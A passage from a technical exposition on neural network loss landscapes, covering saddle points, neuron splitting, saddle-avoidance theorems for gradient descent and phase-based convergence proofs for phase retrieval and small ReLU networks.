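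If the input is a single number, the inner Hessian is too, so it cannot have eigenvalues of both signs. Every local minimum with a non-zero inner Hessian then splits into a line that contains both minima and saddles. The standard small example has two tanh neurons, a Gaussian input and the target 2 tanh(x) − tanh(4x). *Noise-induced degeneration in online learning* (2020) attributes it to Fukumizu and Amari. Two neurons can match this target exactly, but one cannot. If both neurons converge to the best single-neuron fit, they are on such a line, part of which consists of spurious minima.

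These lines can produce plateaus. *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2020) describes how the loss typically almost stops falling partway through training, then drops again after a long wait. It attributes this to attractors that the network's symmetry creates, which draw in a set of starting points with positive volume. Exact gradient flow that reaches the minima on a line stays there. But the loss is flat along the line, so the noise in stochastic gradient descent can move the weights along it until they reach the saddles and escape.

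### Splitting a ReLU neuron

The ReLU has no curvature away from its kink, so splitting behaves differently when the training set is finite. In *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2024) handle the kinks with one-sided derivatives. They call a point stationary if the loss has no downward slope in any direction, which allows upward slopes on both sides of a kink.

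Suppose a neuron at a local minimum is not orthogonal to any training input. After a small shift of its weights, it is still active on the same inputs, and its output on them is linear in its weights. Opposite shifts of two copies therefore cancel, and the split point remains a local minimum whatever the copies' output coefficients are. If the neuron is orthogonal to a training input, the loss can have an upward kink there. Wu and colleagues prove that the split point then remains a minimum if all the coefficients are positive. A zero coefficient turns it into a saddle. A negative coefficient inverts the kink, so the split point is no longer stationary.

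This is consistent with the finding of Safran and colleagues that splitting usually turns a spurious minimum into a strict saddle, because they studied the population loss with Gaussian inputs. Averaging over inputs smooths out the kinks and gives the matrix H′ its curvature. With N training inputs in a fixed dimension, a copy typically has to turn by an angle of order 1/N before it reaches a kink. For large N, the point is therefore a minimum of the empirical loss only within a tiny neighborhood, and at any larger scale the loss looks like a saddle.

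### Inactive neurons

A neuron that outputs nothing because a and w are both zero is also stationary, since its gradient is zero whatever the other neurons do. Adding such a neuron to any stationary point gives another stationary point. The new point is usually a saddle, because the neuron can grow with whichever sign of output weight reduces the error, and the loss then falls at second order.

Wu and colleagues call a neuron an *escape neuron* if its output weight is zero but turning it slightly and giving it some output weight would lower the loss at second order. For networks with a single output, they prove that a stationary point of the empirical loss is a local minimum exactly when it has no escape neurons. Leaving a saddle therefore always involves a neuron with an output weight near zero. But under the smooth population loss, two large copies of a neuron can leave a saddle just by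 moving apart.

A *dead* neuron has non-zero weights but is inactive on every training input. Its gradient is zero, so it never moves, and small changes to its weights have no effect on the loss. Adding dead neurons to a spurious local minimum therefore gives a spurious local minimum at every greater width, provided the data allow dead neurons. With Gaussian inputs and no bias, every neuron is active on half of the distribution, so the population loss has no dead neurons, and a neuron chosen independently of N training inputs is dead with probability 2⁻ᴺ. Adding a bias makes dead neurons much more common.

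Wu and colleagues trained 50 ReLU neurons on five examples, with inputs of the form (x, 1) so that the constant coordinate acts as a bias. About 28% of all weight directions give neurons that are dead for these inputs. The initial weights had a standard deviation of only 5 × 10⁻⁶. The living neurons first gathered into two groups while the loss stayed almost constant. At about 42,000 epochs (passes through the data), one group grew and the loss dropped. After a second plateau, the other group grew at about 152,000 epochs. The third plateau was permanent because the network had reached a spurious local minimum, with no small living neurons left that could lower the loss.

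The first two plateaus were saddles with escape neurons. Balancedness kept |a| ≈ |w| for every neuron, so neurons with small output weights also had small input weights and grew slowly. When Wu and colleagues repeated the run with the same initial directions but weights 175 times as large, the living neurons formed four groups and training reached zero loss. The initial directions alone did not determine the outcome, because the larger weights changed the path before the groups could merge.

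### Why almost every start avoids strict saddles

One step of gradient descent is the map g(w) = w − η∇L(w). Near a stationary point, it multiplies the displacement from that point by I − ηH, where H is the Hessian. Along an eigenvector with curvature −μ, the displacement grows by the factor 1 + ημ at every step. If the loss is exactly quadratic, a run converges to the saddle only if its initial displacement has no component along such directions. These starting points form a subspace of lower dimension, which has zero volume.

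For a general smooth loss, the *centre-stable manifold theorem* gives a curved version of this subspace. Every strict saddle has a small ball around it and a surface through it such that any run that stays in the ball forever lies on the surface. The surface's dimension is the number of non-negative eigenvalues of H. A strict saddle has at least one negative eigenvalue, so the surface has zero volume.

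This is only a local result, and a random start is usually far from the saddle. Lee and colleagues extend it by running gradient descent backwards. A run that converges to the saddle must be on the surface from some step T onwards, so it starts in the set that g carries onto the surface in T steps. Suppose the gradient is Lipschitz with constant K, which means that it changes by at most K times the distance between two points, and suppose η < 1/K. If g sent two different points w and w′ to the same place, then

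|w − w′| = η|∇L(w) − ∇L(w′)| ≤ ηK|w − w′| < |w − w′|,

which is impossible. The map therefore has an inverse, which is also smooth, and a smooth inverse takes sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume. The union over T = 0, 1, 2, … is countable, so it has zero volume too.

The function ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y² illustrates the result. It has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a strict saddle at the origin. With small steps, gradient descent converges to the saddle only if it starts on the line y = 0.

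Lee and colleagues could extend the theorem from one saddle to all of them only if the saddles were countable, because an uncountable union of sets with zero volume can have positive volume. A cube, for example, has positive volume although each of its points has none. Neuron splitting violates the countability condition because it creates lines and planes of saddles. The flat family of saddles for two ReLU neurons that learn a linear function also violates it.

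*Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2016) removed the condition. The surface for one saddle also contains every run that converges to another saddle in the same ball. Countably many of these balls cover all the saddles, by Lindelöf's lemma from topology, so countably many surfaces are enough. In the paper's example, 2xy + 2xz − 2x − y − z, every point of the line (½, s, 1 − s) is a strict saddle. The starting points from which gradient descent converges to the line fill the plane 2x − 1 = √2(y + z − 1), which has zero volume in three dimensions.

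These theorems rule out convergence to a saddle but do not guarantee that the weights converge at all. Lee and colleagues give a sufficient condition for convergence, which is that the weights stay bounded and, near each stationary point, |∇L| is at least a constant times the β-th power of the excess loss, for some β < 1. The PL inequality is the case β = ½. For β ≤ ½, the distance to the limit shrinks exponentially, and for larger β it shrinks at least as fast as k^(−(1 − β)/(2β − 1)) after k steps. Near a minimum where two student neurons share a teacher neuron, the loss is of order ε³ and the gradient is of order ε², so β = ⅔. If this exponent holds throughout the final approach, the distance shrinks like 1/k.

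### Large and changing step sizes

The condition η < 1/K is often impractical, and for many losses no finite K exists. A network with trainable output weights multiplies two layers of weights, so the curvature of its loss grows without limit as the weights grow. Panageas and Piliouras cover such losses, provided gradient descent never leaves some convex region where the curvature is bounded. For example, gradient descent on ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y² with a step size of 1/12 stays in the region |x| < 1, |y| < 2 if it starts there.

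Musat and Boumal (2026), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, need no such region. They prove that gradient descent avoids the strict saddles of any twice continuously differentiable function for almost every constant step size, however large. The map g no longer has to be invertible, as long as it never maps a set of positive volume onto a set of zero volume. This holds if the matrix I − ηH(w) is invertible for almost every w. At a fixed w, the determinant of this matrix is a polynomial in η that equals 1 at η = 0, so it is zero for only finitely many step sizes. Therefore, for almost every η, the determinant is non-zero at almost every w.

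The guarantee fails for some exceptional step sizes. Musat and Boumal construct a smooth function that equals ½(x² − y²) inside the unit circle and ½(x² + y²) outside the circle of radius 2. With step size exactly 1, gradient descent started anywhere outside the larger circle lands on the saddle at the origin in one step. A slightly different step size restores the guarantee.

Their main result concerns *line search*, which chooses each step size during the run. The usual method tries a large step and shrinks it by a fixed factor until the loss falls enough. A tiny change in the weights can change the chosen step size abruptly, so a step is not a smooth map. Musat and Boumal modify the method so that, when the gradient is small, the search starts from the previous step size instead of the original large one. In a run that converges, the step size then eventually stops changing, and the argument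 for constant step sizes applies. The earlier steps don't break the argument, because each uses one of countably many step sizes. The proof does not cover the unmodified method.

Step sizes that follow a schedule need a different argument. As they shrink to zero, g approaches the identity map, so the growth factor 1 + ημ at a saddle tends to 1. Muşat and Boumal (2026), in *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization*, replace the single surface with a sequence of surfaces, one for each step. They prove avoidance for common schedules, including η₀/(k + 1)^γ with 0 < γ ≤ 1, for almost every initial step size η₀. Their proof requires the step sizes to have an infinite sum. If the sum is finite, the product of the growth factors stays bounded, and a run that comes close to the saddle might never escape.

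Gradient flow needs no condition on step size. If the flow exists for all times, the map that takes each point to its position after one unit of time is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so the original argument applies to this map.

### Slow escapes and spurious minima

None of these theorems bounds how long a run stays near a saddle. A single strict saddle usually delays a run only modestly, because the escape time grows only logarithmically as the initial distance from the bad surface shrinks. Under gradient flow on x² − y², a run that starts at y₀ = 10⁻⁶ reaches y = 1 after about 7 units of time.

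The delays can multiply when a run passes near several saddles in turn. Suppose the coordinate that will lead away from the next saddle shrinks at rate p during a wait of length T at the current one. If it later grows at rate q, it takes time (p/q)T to recover. With p = 2q, each wait is twice as long as the one before, so after twenty more saddles the wait is about a million times as long as the first.

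Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, prove that gradient descent can take exponentially long even on well-behaved functions with fairly natural random starts. Adding random perturbations lets it find an approximate local minimum in polynomial time. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, gives a two-dimensional function on which gradient descent takes exponentially many steps to escape if it starts in an exponentially thin band around one axis.

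Training can avoid saddles and still end at a spurious minimum, as it did in most runs where the teacher and student each had 17 neurons. The theorems don't rule this out, because they guarantee a local minimum without bounding its loss.

### Non-strict saddles

The Hessian of x³ is zero at the saddle x = 0, so I − ηH is the identity and no direction grows at first order. The surface in the centre-stable manifold theorem then has the full dimension of the space, so the theorem does not rule out convergence to the saddle from a set of positive measure. The result that gradient descent avoids strict saddles from almost every start cannot extend to non-strict saddles in general, because gradient descent on x³ converges to 0 from small positive starts.

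Deep networks have such saddles even without ReLUs. The simplest three-layer linear network multiplies its input by three weights, x, y and z. If the correct factor is 1, its loss is ½(xyz − 1)². This equals ½ − xyz plus a term of degree six, so the loss near the origin falls only at third order.

Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2026), in *Avoidance of Non-Strict Saddle Points by Blow-Up*, prove that gradient flow almost surely avoids some of these saddles. Let P be the lowest-order part of the loss near the saddle, a polynomial in which every term has the same degree k. Write the displacement from the saddle as a length ρ times a direction z on the unit sphere, and let p be the restriction of P to the sphere. If we ignore higher-order terms, gradient flow gives

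dρ/dt = −kρ^(k−1) p(z),

dz/dt = −ρ^(k−2) ∇p(z),

where ∇p is the gradient along the sphere. Dividing both velocities by ρ^(k−2) changes the speed of the flow but not its path. The direction then follows the ordinary gradient flow of p, whatever the length is. This change of variables is the *blow-up*.

The length shrinks only while p(z) is positive. To reach the saddle, the direction must therefore settle at a stationary point of p with p ≥ 0. If p has a direction of negative curvature at every such point, the argument for strict saddles applies on the sphere, and almost every run turns towards negative p and moves away. In two dimensions, for example, P = x³ − 3xy² equals ρ³ cos 3φ in polar coordinates. Only runs that start at angles of 0°, 120° or 240° reach the saddle, and all others turn away from these rays.

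The condition holds for the three-layer example, where p = −xyz has 14 stationary points on the sphere. Four are minima with p < 0, and four are maxima with p > 0. The other six lie on the coordinate axes, where p is zero and has negative curvature in some direction. Almost no starting point therefore leads to the origin. For x³, the sphere consists of only the two points +1 and −1, so a run that starts at positive x cannot change direction to avoid the origin.

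Achour and colleagues also require the stationary points of p to be isolated. They prove that the all-zero point of a deep linear network meets their other conditions whenever the inputs and targets are correlated. But with several neurons per layer, rotating a hidden layer leaves the loss unchanged, so the stationary points of p typically form continuous families rather than isolated points. They conjecture that avoidance holds without this requirement. Their theorems cover gradient flow, not gradient descent with finite steps.

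They also do not cover the non-strict saddles that neuron splitting creates when one copy has output weight zero. Near these saddles, the lowest-order part of the loss, p, is quadratic and never negative. It has minima on the sphere with value zero, and p has no direction of negative curvature at those minima.

### Kinks and special initialisations

The strict-saddle theorems all assume that the loss has continuous second derivatives. With Gaussian inputs, the population loss of a two-layer ReLU network has them wherever no student weight vector is zero. It lacks them where a weight vector is zero, which is where training from small weights begins and where a student neuron opposed to its teacher ends up. The empirical loss also has a kink wherever a neuron with a non-zero output weight is orthogonal to a training input. The set of kinks has zero volume, but gradient flow can reach it and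 stay there. In the first run of Wu and colleagues, one group of neurons settled in a direction exactly orthogonal to a training input, so the loss was not smooth at any of the saddles the run passed.

Wu and colleagues prove that, with a single output, every saddle of the empirical loss has a path along which the loss falls at second order. For a smooth function, this would make the saddle strict. Without continuous second derivatives, such a path does not guarantee that gradient descent avoids the saddle. Musat and Boumal cite an example by Davis and Drusvyatskiy in which the gradient is continuous and such a path leads away from a point, yet gradient descent converges to that point from a set of starts with positive volume.

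"Almost every start" refers to the space of all weights, but many proofs for ReLU networks assume a balanced initialisation. Balanced starts have zero volume in that space and stay balanced under gradient flow, so a theorem about almost every start could hold even if training failed from all of them. For example, a single student neuron that starts balanced with a negative output weight always fails and ends up at the origin, even though the loss can decrease from there. With teacher neuron v, setting the output weight to a = δ and the input weights to w = δv gives a loss of ¼(1 − δ²)², which falls at second order in δ.

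Identical neurons are another special case. If two student neurons start with the same weights, gradient flow keeps their weights equal, so they can never escape a saddle if doing so requires them to move apart.

Unbalanced starts do not always help. If the single student starts with a < −|w|, then a² − |w|² is positive and constant, so a can never reach zero and stays negative. The input weights shrink to zero, and the loss tends to ¼. The set of such starts has positive volume, but this does not contradict the theorems, because each run ends at a local minimum on a kink.

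To prove that a particular network learns, we therefore have to follow its weights from the initialisation that training uses. The proof must bound how close the weights come to a saddle, such as the one on the bisector between two teacher neurons, and how long they stay near it. It must then show where they go next.

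## How a proof in phases works

A proof in phases follows a handful of numbers instead of the full weights, and uses a different approximation of their dynamics for each stretch of training. Most such proofs take the same steps:

1. Choose summary statistics that determine the loss, and write down their velocities.
2. For each stretch of training, split the velocity into a dominant term, simple enough to solve, and a remainder.
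3. Define the end of the phase as a stopping time, which is the first time at which a chosen statistic reaches a chosen value.
4. List the bounds that keep the remainder small, assume that they hold up to some moment within the phase, and show that none of them can be the first to fail.
5. Show that later phases do not undo what earlier phases achieved.
6. Finish in a region around a global minimum where one inequality forces convergence.

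The proof assumes the bounds in order to prove them, but this is not circular. The bounds hold at the start, so if any of them ever failed, there would be a first moment of failure. All the bounds hold until that moment, so the proof can use them to compute the velocity there. If this velocity points back into the permitted range, the failure cannot happen. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument for networks that learn a linear function.

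### Phase retrieval with an exact solution

In phase retrieval, the label of an input x is (w\*·x)², which reveals the size of w\*·x but not its sign. The student computes (w·x)², so it is a single neuron with a quadratic activation. Let w\* have length 1, and let the loss be

L(w) = E[((w·x)² − (w\*·x)²)²].

Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, compute this loss for Gaussian inputs with any variances. When all variances are 1, E[(w·x)⁴] = 3|w|⁴ and E[(w·x)²(w\*·x)²] = |w|² + 2(w·w\*)². With s = |w|² and m the cosine of the angle between w and w\*, the loss is

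L = 3s² + 3 − 2s − 4m²s,

and gradient flow is

dw/dt = 4(1 − 3s)w + 8(w·w\*)w\*.

The first term only changes the length of w. The second pulls w towards w\*, or towards −w\* if the overlap w·w\* is negative, and it is weak when the overlap is small. Taking the inner product with w\* gives

d(w·w\*)/dt = 12(1 − s)(w·w\*),

and taking it with 2w gives

ds/dt = s(8 + 16m² − 24s).

Since m = (w·w\*)/√s, the relative growth rate of m is 12(1 − s) minus half of 8 + 16m² − 24s. The terms in s cancel, which leaves

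dm/dt = 8m(1 − m²).

The loss has no spurious local minima. Its global minima are w\* and −w\*, and the origin is a local maximum with loss 3. The remaining stationary points are the vectors with m = 0 and s = 1/3, which have loss 8/3. At each of them the Hessian has eigenvalue −8 along w\*, 8 along w and 0 in all other directions, so they form a continuous family of strict saddles.

The equation for m has an exact solution, in which the ratio m/√(1 − m²) grows in proportion to e^(8t). In dimension 10,000, a random start typically has a cosine of about 1/√10,000 = 0.01 in absolute value. From m = 0.01, the cosine reaches 0.5 after ln(0.577/0.01)/8 ≈ 0.51 units of time. The equation for s also has an exact solution, which gives the following run from s = 1.

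| Time | m | s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.476 | 2.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.049 | 0.386 | 2.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.110 | 0.358 | 2.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.238 | 0.356 | 2.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.479 | 0.398 | 2.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.772 | 0.555 | 1.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.986 | 0.949 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.005 |

The length first adjusts to its value at the saddles. The loss then stays close to 8/3 between times 0.1 and 0.4, while m grows more than tenfold. A proof that tracked only the loss would therefore miss the growth in m that ends the plateau. Increasing the dimension d a hundredfold lengthens the plateau by only about 0.29 units of time.

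### The same run without the exact solution

The cancellation that isolates m is fragile. One step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the part of w along w\* by 1 + 12η(1 − s), and the perpendicular part by 1 + 4η(1 − 3s). The ratio m/√(1 − m²) is therefore multiplied by

1 + 8η/(1 + 4η(1 − 3s)),

which depends on s. To control m, a proof now has to control s as well.

This is easy for η = 0.01. If s is at most 1, the next value of s is at most s(1 + 0.12(1 − s))², which is also at most 1. A run that starts with s ≤ 1 therefore keeps s ≤ 1, and the ratio grows by a factor between 1.076 and 1.087 at every step. So m takes between 49 and 55 steps to go from 0.01 to 0.5. The exact flow takes the equivalent of 51 steps.

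Noise makes the full argument necessary. Suppose the velocities of m and s each contain an unknown error that is guaranteed to be at most 0.01 only while s ≤ 2. The first phase starts at m = 0.01 and s = 1 and ends when m reaches ½. The proof must show that m ≥ 0.01 and s ≤ 2 throughout this phase.

While both hold, 8m(1 − m²) is at least 6m, so

dm/dt ≥ 6m − 0.01 ≥ 5m.

This is positive, so the bound on m cannot be the first to fail. If s reached 2, its velocity would be at most 2(8 + 4 − 48) + 0.01, which is negative, so the bound on s cannot be the first to fail either. Both bounds therefore hold for the whole phase. Since m grows at least as fast as 0.01e^(5t), the phase ends by time ln(50)/5 ≈ 0.78. The true time is 0.51, but the bound of 0.78 holds for any errors within their limit.

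At the start, the dominant term 8m(1 − m²) is only about 0.08, so an error of 0.1 could cancel it and prevent the escape. A typical start has m ≈ 1/√d, so the tolerable error shrinks as the dimension d grows. When the error comes from finite data, the sample must be large enough to keep the error within this limit.

The next phase cannot undo this progress, because the dominant term is 3 at m = ½ and an error of 0.01 cannot push m back below ½. With m above ½, the velocity of s is clearly positive at s = 1/3, and s moves away from its value at the saddles. Both statistics then approach 1.

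For the last phase, suppose that the errors have died out. Li and Yuan (2017), in *Convergence Analysis of Two-layer Neural Networks with ReLU Activation*, use a condition called *one-point convexity*. A loss is δ-one-point strongly convex in a region, with respect to a minimum w\*, if

−∇L(w)·(w\* − w) ≥ δ|w\* − w|²

everywhere in the region. The velocity then always has a component towards w\*, and under gradient flow the distance to w\* shrinks at least as fast as e^(−δt). The loss can still be non-convex along lines that do not pass through w\*.

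In phase retrieval, let α = w·w\*, and let b be the squared length of the part of w perpendicular to w\*. The left side of the condition is then

12α(1 + α)(1 − α)² + (24α² − 12α − 4 + 12b)b.

For α ≥ 0.8 this is at least 1.76((1 − α)² + b), so the condition holds with δ = 1.76. Every point within distance 0.2 of w\* has α ≥ 0.8. A run that enters this ball moves closer to w\* from then on, so it never leaves. The run in the table is inside the ball by time 0.8.

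One-point convexity implies the PL inequality where the curvature is bounded. One-point convexity gives |∇L| ≥ δ|w\* − w|, and if the curvature in the ball is at most K, the loss is at most K|w\* − w|²/2, so |∇L|² ≥ (2δ²/K)L. The converse fails when the global minima form a continuous family. The gradient is zero at every other minimum in the family, which violates one-point convexity, but the PL inequality can still hold.

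### Unequal input variances

Real inputs usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Braun, Loureiro and colleagues study phase retrieval with Gaussian inputs whose i-th coordinate has variance λᵢ proportional to i^(−a), for some a > 1, with total variance 1. The loss keeps its form, 3s² + 3 − 2s − 4u², if s = Σλᵢwᵢ² and u = Σλᵢwᵢwᵢ\*, and the target is scaled so that Σλᵢ(wᵢ\*)² = 1. But the dynamics become

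ds/dt = 8(1 − 3s)s₂ + 16u u₂,

du/dt = 4(1 − 3s)u₂ + 8u Σλᵢ²(wᵢ\*)²,

where s₂ and u₂ are the same sums with λᵢ² in place of λᵢ. Their velocities involve sums with λᵢ³, and so on without end. Two equations have turned into an infinite chain, and Braun, Loureiro and colleagues divide training into phases to make it tractable.

In the first phase s is small, so 1 − 3s is close to 1 and the chain becomes linear. The overlap u then grows exponentially at a rate ρ that solves

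8 Σ λᵢ²(wᵢ\*)²/(ρ − 4λᵢ) = 1.

If all the variances were 1/d, ρ would be 12/d. With power-law variances, ρ is larger than 4λ₁, which stays bounded away from zero as d grows, so the overlap reaches a constant size in a time of order log d.

The second phase begins with s crossing 1/3, its value at the saddles. If u and u₂ are positive, both terms in ds/dt are non-negative while s ≤ 1/3, so s rises. Just above 1/3 the first term turns negative, but its size is proportional to the distance from 1/3, so in a thin enough band the second term outweighs it. Once s has passed the top of this band, it cannot fall back below it. The argument requires u₂ to be positive when the phase begins, so the analysis of the first phase must also prove this, even though u₂ does not appear in the loss.

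After the crossing, u and s approach 1 much more slowly than with equal variances. The proven bound on the time to get within ε of 1 is of order ε^(−2a/(a−1)) log(1/ε), which is about ε⁻⁴ for a = 2 and ε⁻³ for a = 3. With equal variances, the bound is of order log(1/ε). Both are upper bounds, but simulations also show slower convergence.

Even when the loss is small, w may be far from w\*, because coordinates with small variance contribute little to the loss. Each coordinate approaches its target at a rate of about 8λᵢ, so for a = 2 and d = 1,000, the last coordinate needs about 200,000 units of time. The mean squared error over all coordinates stays near its initial level until u and s have nearly converged, and falls only in a third phase. The theorems cover gradient flow but not stochastic gradient descent.

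High variance can also lead training to the wrong direction. In *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment*, Braun, Bao and colleagues (2026) study inputs with variance 1 + λ in one direction perpendicular to w\* and variance 1 in all other directions. The student has d quadratic neurons, so its output is xᵀMx for a matrix M. With a small symmetric initialization, three coefficients describe M throughout training: a for the direction of w\*, b for the high-variance direction and c for all the others.

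Under gradient flow, a initially grows at rate 24, b at rate 8(1 + λ) and c at rate 8. If λ is larger than 2, the useless direction grows fastest, and the alignment of the student with w\* can get worse. A barrier stops this growth. Let B = (1 + λ)b and r = a + B + (d − 2)c. Then

db/dt = 8(1 + λ)b(1 − r − 2B).

Since r is at least B, the velocity cannot be positive at B = 1/3, so B never exceeds 1/3. A student that has learned only the useless direction up to this level is at a saddle with s = 1/3 and u = 0. The coefficient a keeps growing there, at a rate of about 21, and eventually dominates. The first phase ends when b stops growing, and the second when a reaches a fixed level.

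With finite steps, a barrier is harder to prove because a single step can jump over it. Each coefficient is also multiplied by (1 − ηg)², where the gradient determines g. The extra term η²g² is harmless while g is large, but it can change the outcome near a turning point, where the leading effect vanishes. Braun, Bao and colleagues show that for η ≤ 1/(16(1 + λ)) any overshoot is of order η, and that runs cannot leave certain contracting regions once they enter. In their simulations, gradient descent with larger steps failed to align when λ was large. They suggest the large steps may have broken the barrier.

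They also analyse spectral gradient descent, an idealised version of the optimiser Muon. It keeps the singular vectors of the gradient matrix but sets all its singular values to 1, so all three components grow at comparable speeds. Their bounds on the number of steps needed to align with w\* are of order √(d + λ) for spectral gradient descent and (1 + λ) log d for gradient descent. By these bounds, spectral gradient descent is faster only if λ is larger than roughly √d/log d.

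### A first phase that moves the wrong way

In ordinary phase retrieval the cosine m improves from the start. Li and Yuan analyse a ReLU network in which neither the distance to the solution nor the direction of the velocity shows early progress. Their student is

f(x) = Σᵢ ReLU((eᵢ + wᵢ)·x),

where eᵢ is the i-th coordinate vector and wᵢ is column i of the trainable d × d matrix W. The teacher has the same form with a matrix W\*, and the inputs are Gaussian. The fixed vectors eᵢ distinguish the neurons, so exchanging two columns of W changes the function.

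The summary statistic for the first phase is the difference in total length between the teacher's and the student's neurons:

g = Σᵢ (|eᵢ + wᵢ\*| − |eᵢ + wᵢ|).

If W and W\* are small, the velocity is approximately, up to a constant factor,

(π/2)(W\* − W)(I + uuᵀ) + (W\* − W)ᵀ − 2Diag(W\* − W) + gN.

Here u is the vector of ones, Diag keeps only the diagonal entries, and N is the matrix I + W with its columns scaled to length 1. If the student's total length is too small, the last term lengthens every neuron, including those that are already too long. Since g can be of order √d at the start, this term can outweigh the others and make the velocity point away from W\*. The distance to W\* can then grow even though the loss still falls.

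Tracking g alone was not enough for Li and Yuan to show that it shrinks, so they also track the length of the vector (W\* − W)u. At each step, both quantities shrink by a fraction of order ηd, and each receives a small contribution from the other. Solving the two resulting inequalities together shows that each step multiplies |g| by at most 1 − ηd/2 until |g| is at most 197γ², which takes at most 1/(16η) steps. Here γ ≤ 1/100 bounds the spectral norms of W and W\* (the most they can stretch a vector).

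The inequalities require W to stay small, so a separate lemma must show that the first phase does not push W too far. The geometric decay of g makes this plausible. Each step moves a neuron by about ηg along its own direction, and these steps add up to at most about 2g₀/d, where g₀ is the initial size of g. If g₀ is of order √d, the total is of order 1/√d per neuron. A further lemma shows that g and W remain small afterwards, so training does not return to the first phase.

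Once |g| is at most 0.1, the loss is one-point convex with respect to W\*. The main term contributes π/2 ≈ 1.571 to the constant, the other first-order terms reduce it by at most about 1.3, and the higher-order terms reduce it by at most 0.085. This leaves about 0.186 to cover g and the remaining small errors, and Li and Yuan prove the condition with δ = 0.03. With suitable step sizes, stochastic gradient descent then reduces the expected squared distance to W\* at a rate of order (log T)/T, where T is the number of steps.

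In an experiment with d = 1,500 and W\* = 0, the inner product between the velocity and the direction to W\* was negative for about 15 steps and then turned positive. Meanwhile g fell steadily and the distance to W\* hardly changed.

The theorem is consistent with the existence of spurious minima in ReLU networks of equal width, because W and W\* are so small that each student neuron starts close to its own teacher neuron and none starts out anti-aligned. A standard random initialisation, with entries of standard deviation 1/√d, has a spectral norm of about 2, which is 200 times larger than the theorem allows. However, in Li and Yuan's experiments with d = 100, all five runs reached W\* even though the norms were about 0.6. The same network without the fixed vectors eᵢ did not reach it.

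### A last phase without a PL inequality

One-point convexity suits Li and Yuan's network because the network has a single solution. *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (Xu and Du, 2023) studies a case with a continuous family of solutions, because several student neurons can share one teacher neuron. The teacher is one ReLU neuron v, and the student is a sum of n ≥ 2 ReLU neurons w₁, …, wₙ with output weights fixed at 1. The inputs are Gaussian, and the student starts from very small random weights.

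In the first phase, the student neurons are too small to affect the error. Each one moves as a lone student would without the shrinking term in its velocity, so it grows and turns towards v. Small neurons turn quickly, so all of them align with v before their combined output is large enough to affect the error. The proof bounds their lengths and velocities together, because a short neuron has a bounded velocity and therefore stays short for a known time.

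The angles need more care because the remainder can exceed the dominant term once an angle is very small. Xu and Du therefore do not try to prove that the angle always falls. Let θᵢ be the angle between wᵢ and v, and let χ = sin²(θᵢ/2). For a small target ε₁, they show that one step of size η gives

χ(t + 1) − ε₁² ≤ (1 − η|v|/(12|wᵢ(t + 1)|))(χ(t) − ε₁²).

This holds whether χ is above or below ε₁², so the proof can apply it repeatedly without checking which case holds. At the end of the phase, every angle is at most 4ε₁.

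The second phase makes up the missing length, H = |v| − Σᵢ wᵢ·v/|v|. With all angles small, every student has nearly the same velocity, ½(v − Σⱼwⱼ). The students therefore lengthen together, and their components along v stay within a factor of two of one another. H shrinks exponentially, and each step multiplies it by about 1 − nη/2. Xu and Du end the phase while H is still clearly larger than the errors from the angles, because the approximation is no longer accurate after that.

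Could the growing students turn away from v again? The bound on each angle involves all the other angles, which may be larger, so it does not close by itself. Xu and Du add the angles up in a potential,

V = Σᵢ sin²(θᵢ/2),

whose growth they can bound in terms of V alone. During the second phase V can grow by at most a fixed power of 1/ε₂, where ε₂ is the largest angle that the third phase permits. The angles therefore stay below ε₂ if the first phase has made them small enough.

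The proof has to choose its parameters backwards, starting from the last phase, and this is costly:

- The third phase needs angles of order ε₂ = n⁻¹⁴.
- The second phase then needs ε₁ of order ε₂⁶n^(−1/2), which is n^(−84.5).
- The first phase needs initial lengths of order ε₁⁵⁰/n relative to |v|, which is n⁻⁴²²⁶.

For two students, this is about 10⁻¹²⁷², far below the smallest positive number that standard computer arithmetic can represent. The theorem therefore establishes the mechanism but does not provide a usable initialisation. In Xu and Du's experiments, weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 showed the same slow convergence.

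Proofs in phases do not always need tiny starting weights. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (*Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, 2026) start with neurons of length about 1, which interact from the beginning. Their target is a sum of r neurons with perpendicular directions and an even activation, such as the absolute value. With Gaussian inputs, the loss splits into separate errors for the polynomial components of each degree. Up to logarithmic factors, the network learns the mean after a time of order 1/r, the second-degree part after a time of order 1, and the rest after a time of order r.

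Once the student has fitted the mean, the total squared length of its neurons is nearly fixed, so useful directions can grow only if others shrink. Length first moves from irrelevant directions into the space spanned by the target, and then to the neurons that align with single target directions. The proof uses weight decay and a slightly modified gradient flow, and requires r to lie roughly between log²d and log³d.

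In Xu and Du's third phase, the student is close to a solution, but no PL inequality holds there. They prove the weaker bound

|∇L| ≥ cL^(2/3),

where c depends on n and |v|. Under gradient flow, dL/dt = −|∇L|² ≤ −c²L^(4/3). The quantity L^(−1/3) therefore grows at a rate of at least c²/3, and the loss falls at least as fast as t⁻³. For gradient descent, Xu and Du prove that the loss after T further steps is at most of order n⁴|v|²/(ηT)³.

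The exponent ⅔ also lets the proof show that the students stay away from the origin, where the loss has a kink. If the loss falls like t⁻³, the gradient bound falls like t⁻², so the total remaining movement is finite. The bound |∇L| ≥ cL would give only a loss of order 1/t. The bound on the movement would then grow without limit, so the proof could not rule out a student shrinking to zero.

The earlier example of two students at v/2 + εu and v/2 − εu, with u perpendicular to v, shows where the slowness comes from. If u and v have length 1, the loss is 4ε³/(3π) to leading order, and gradient flow gives

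dε/dt = −2ε²/π.

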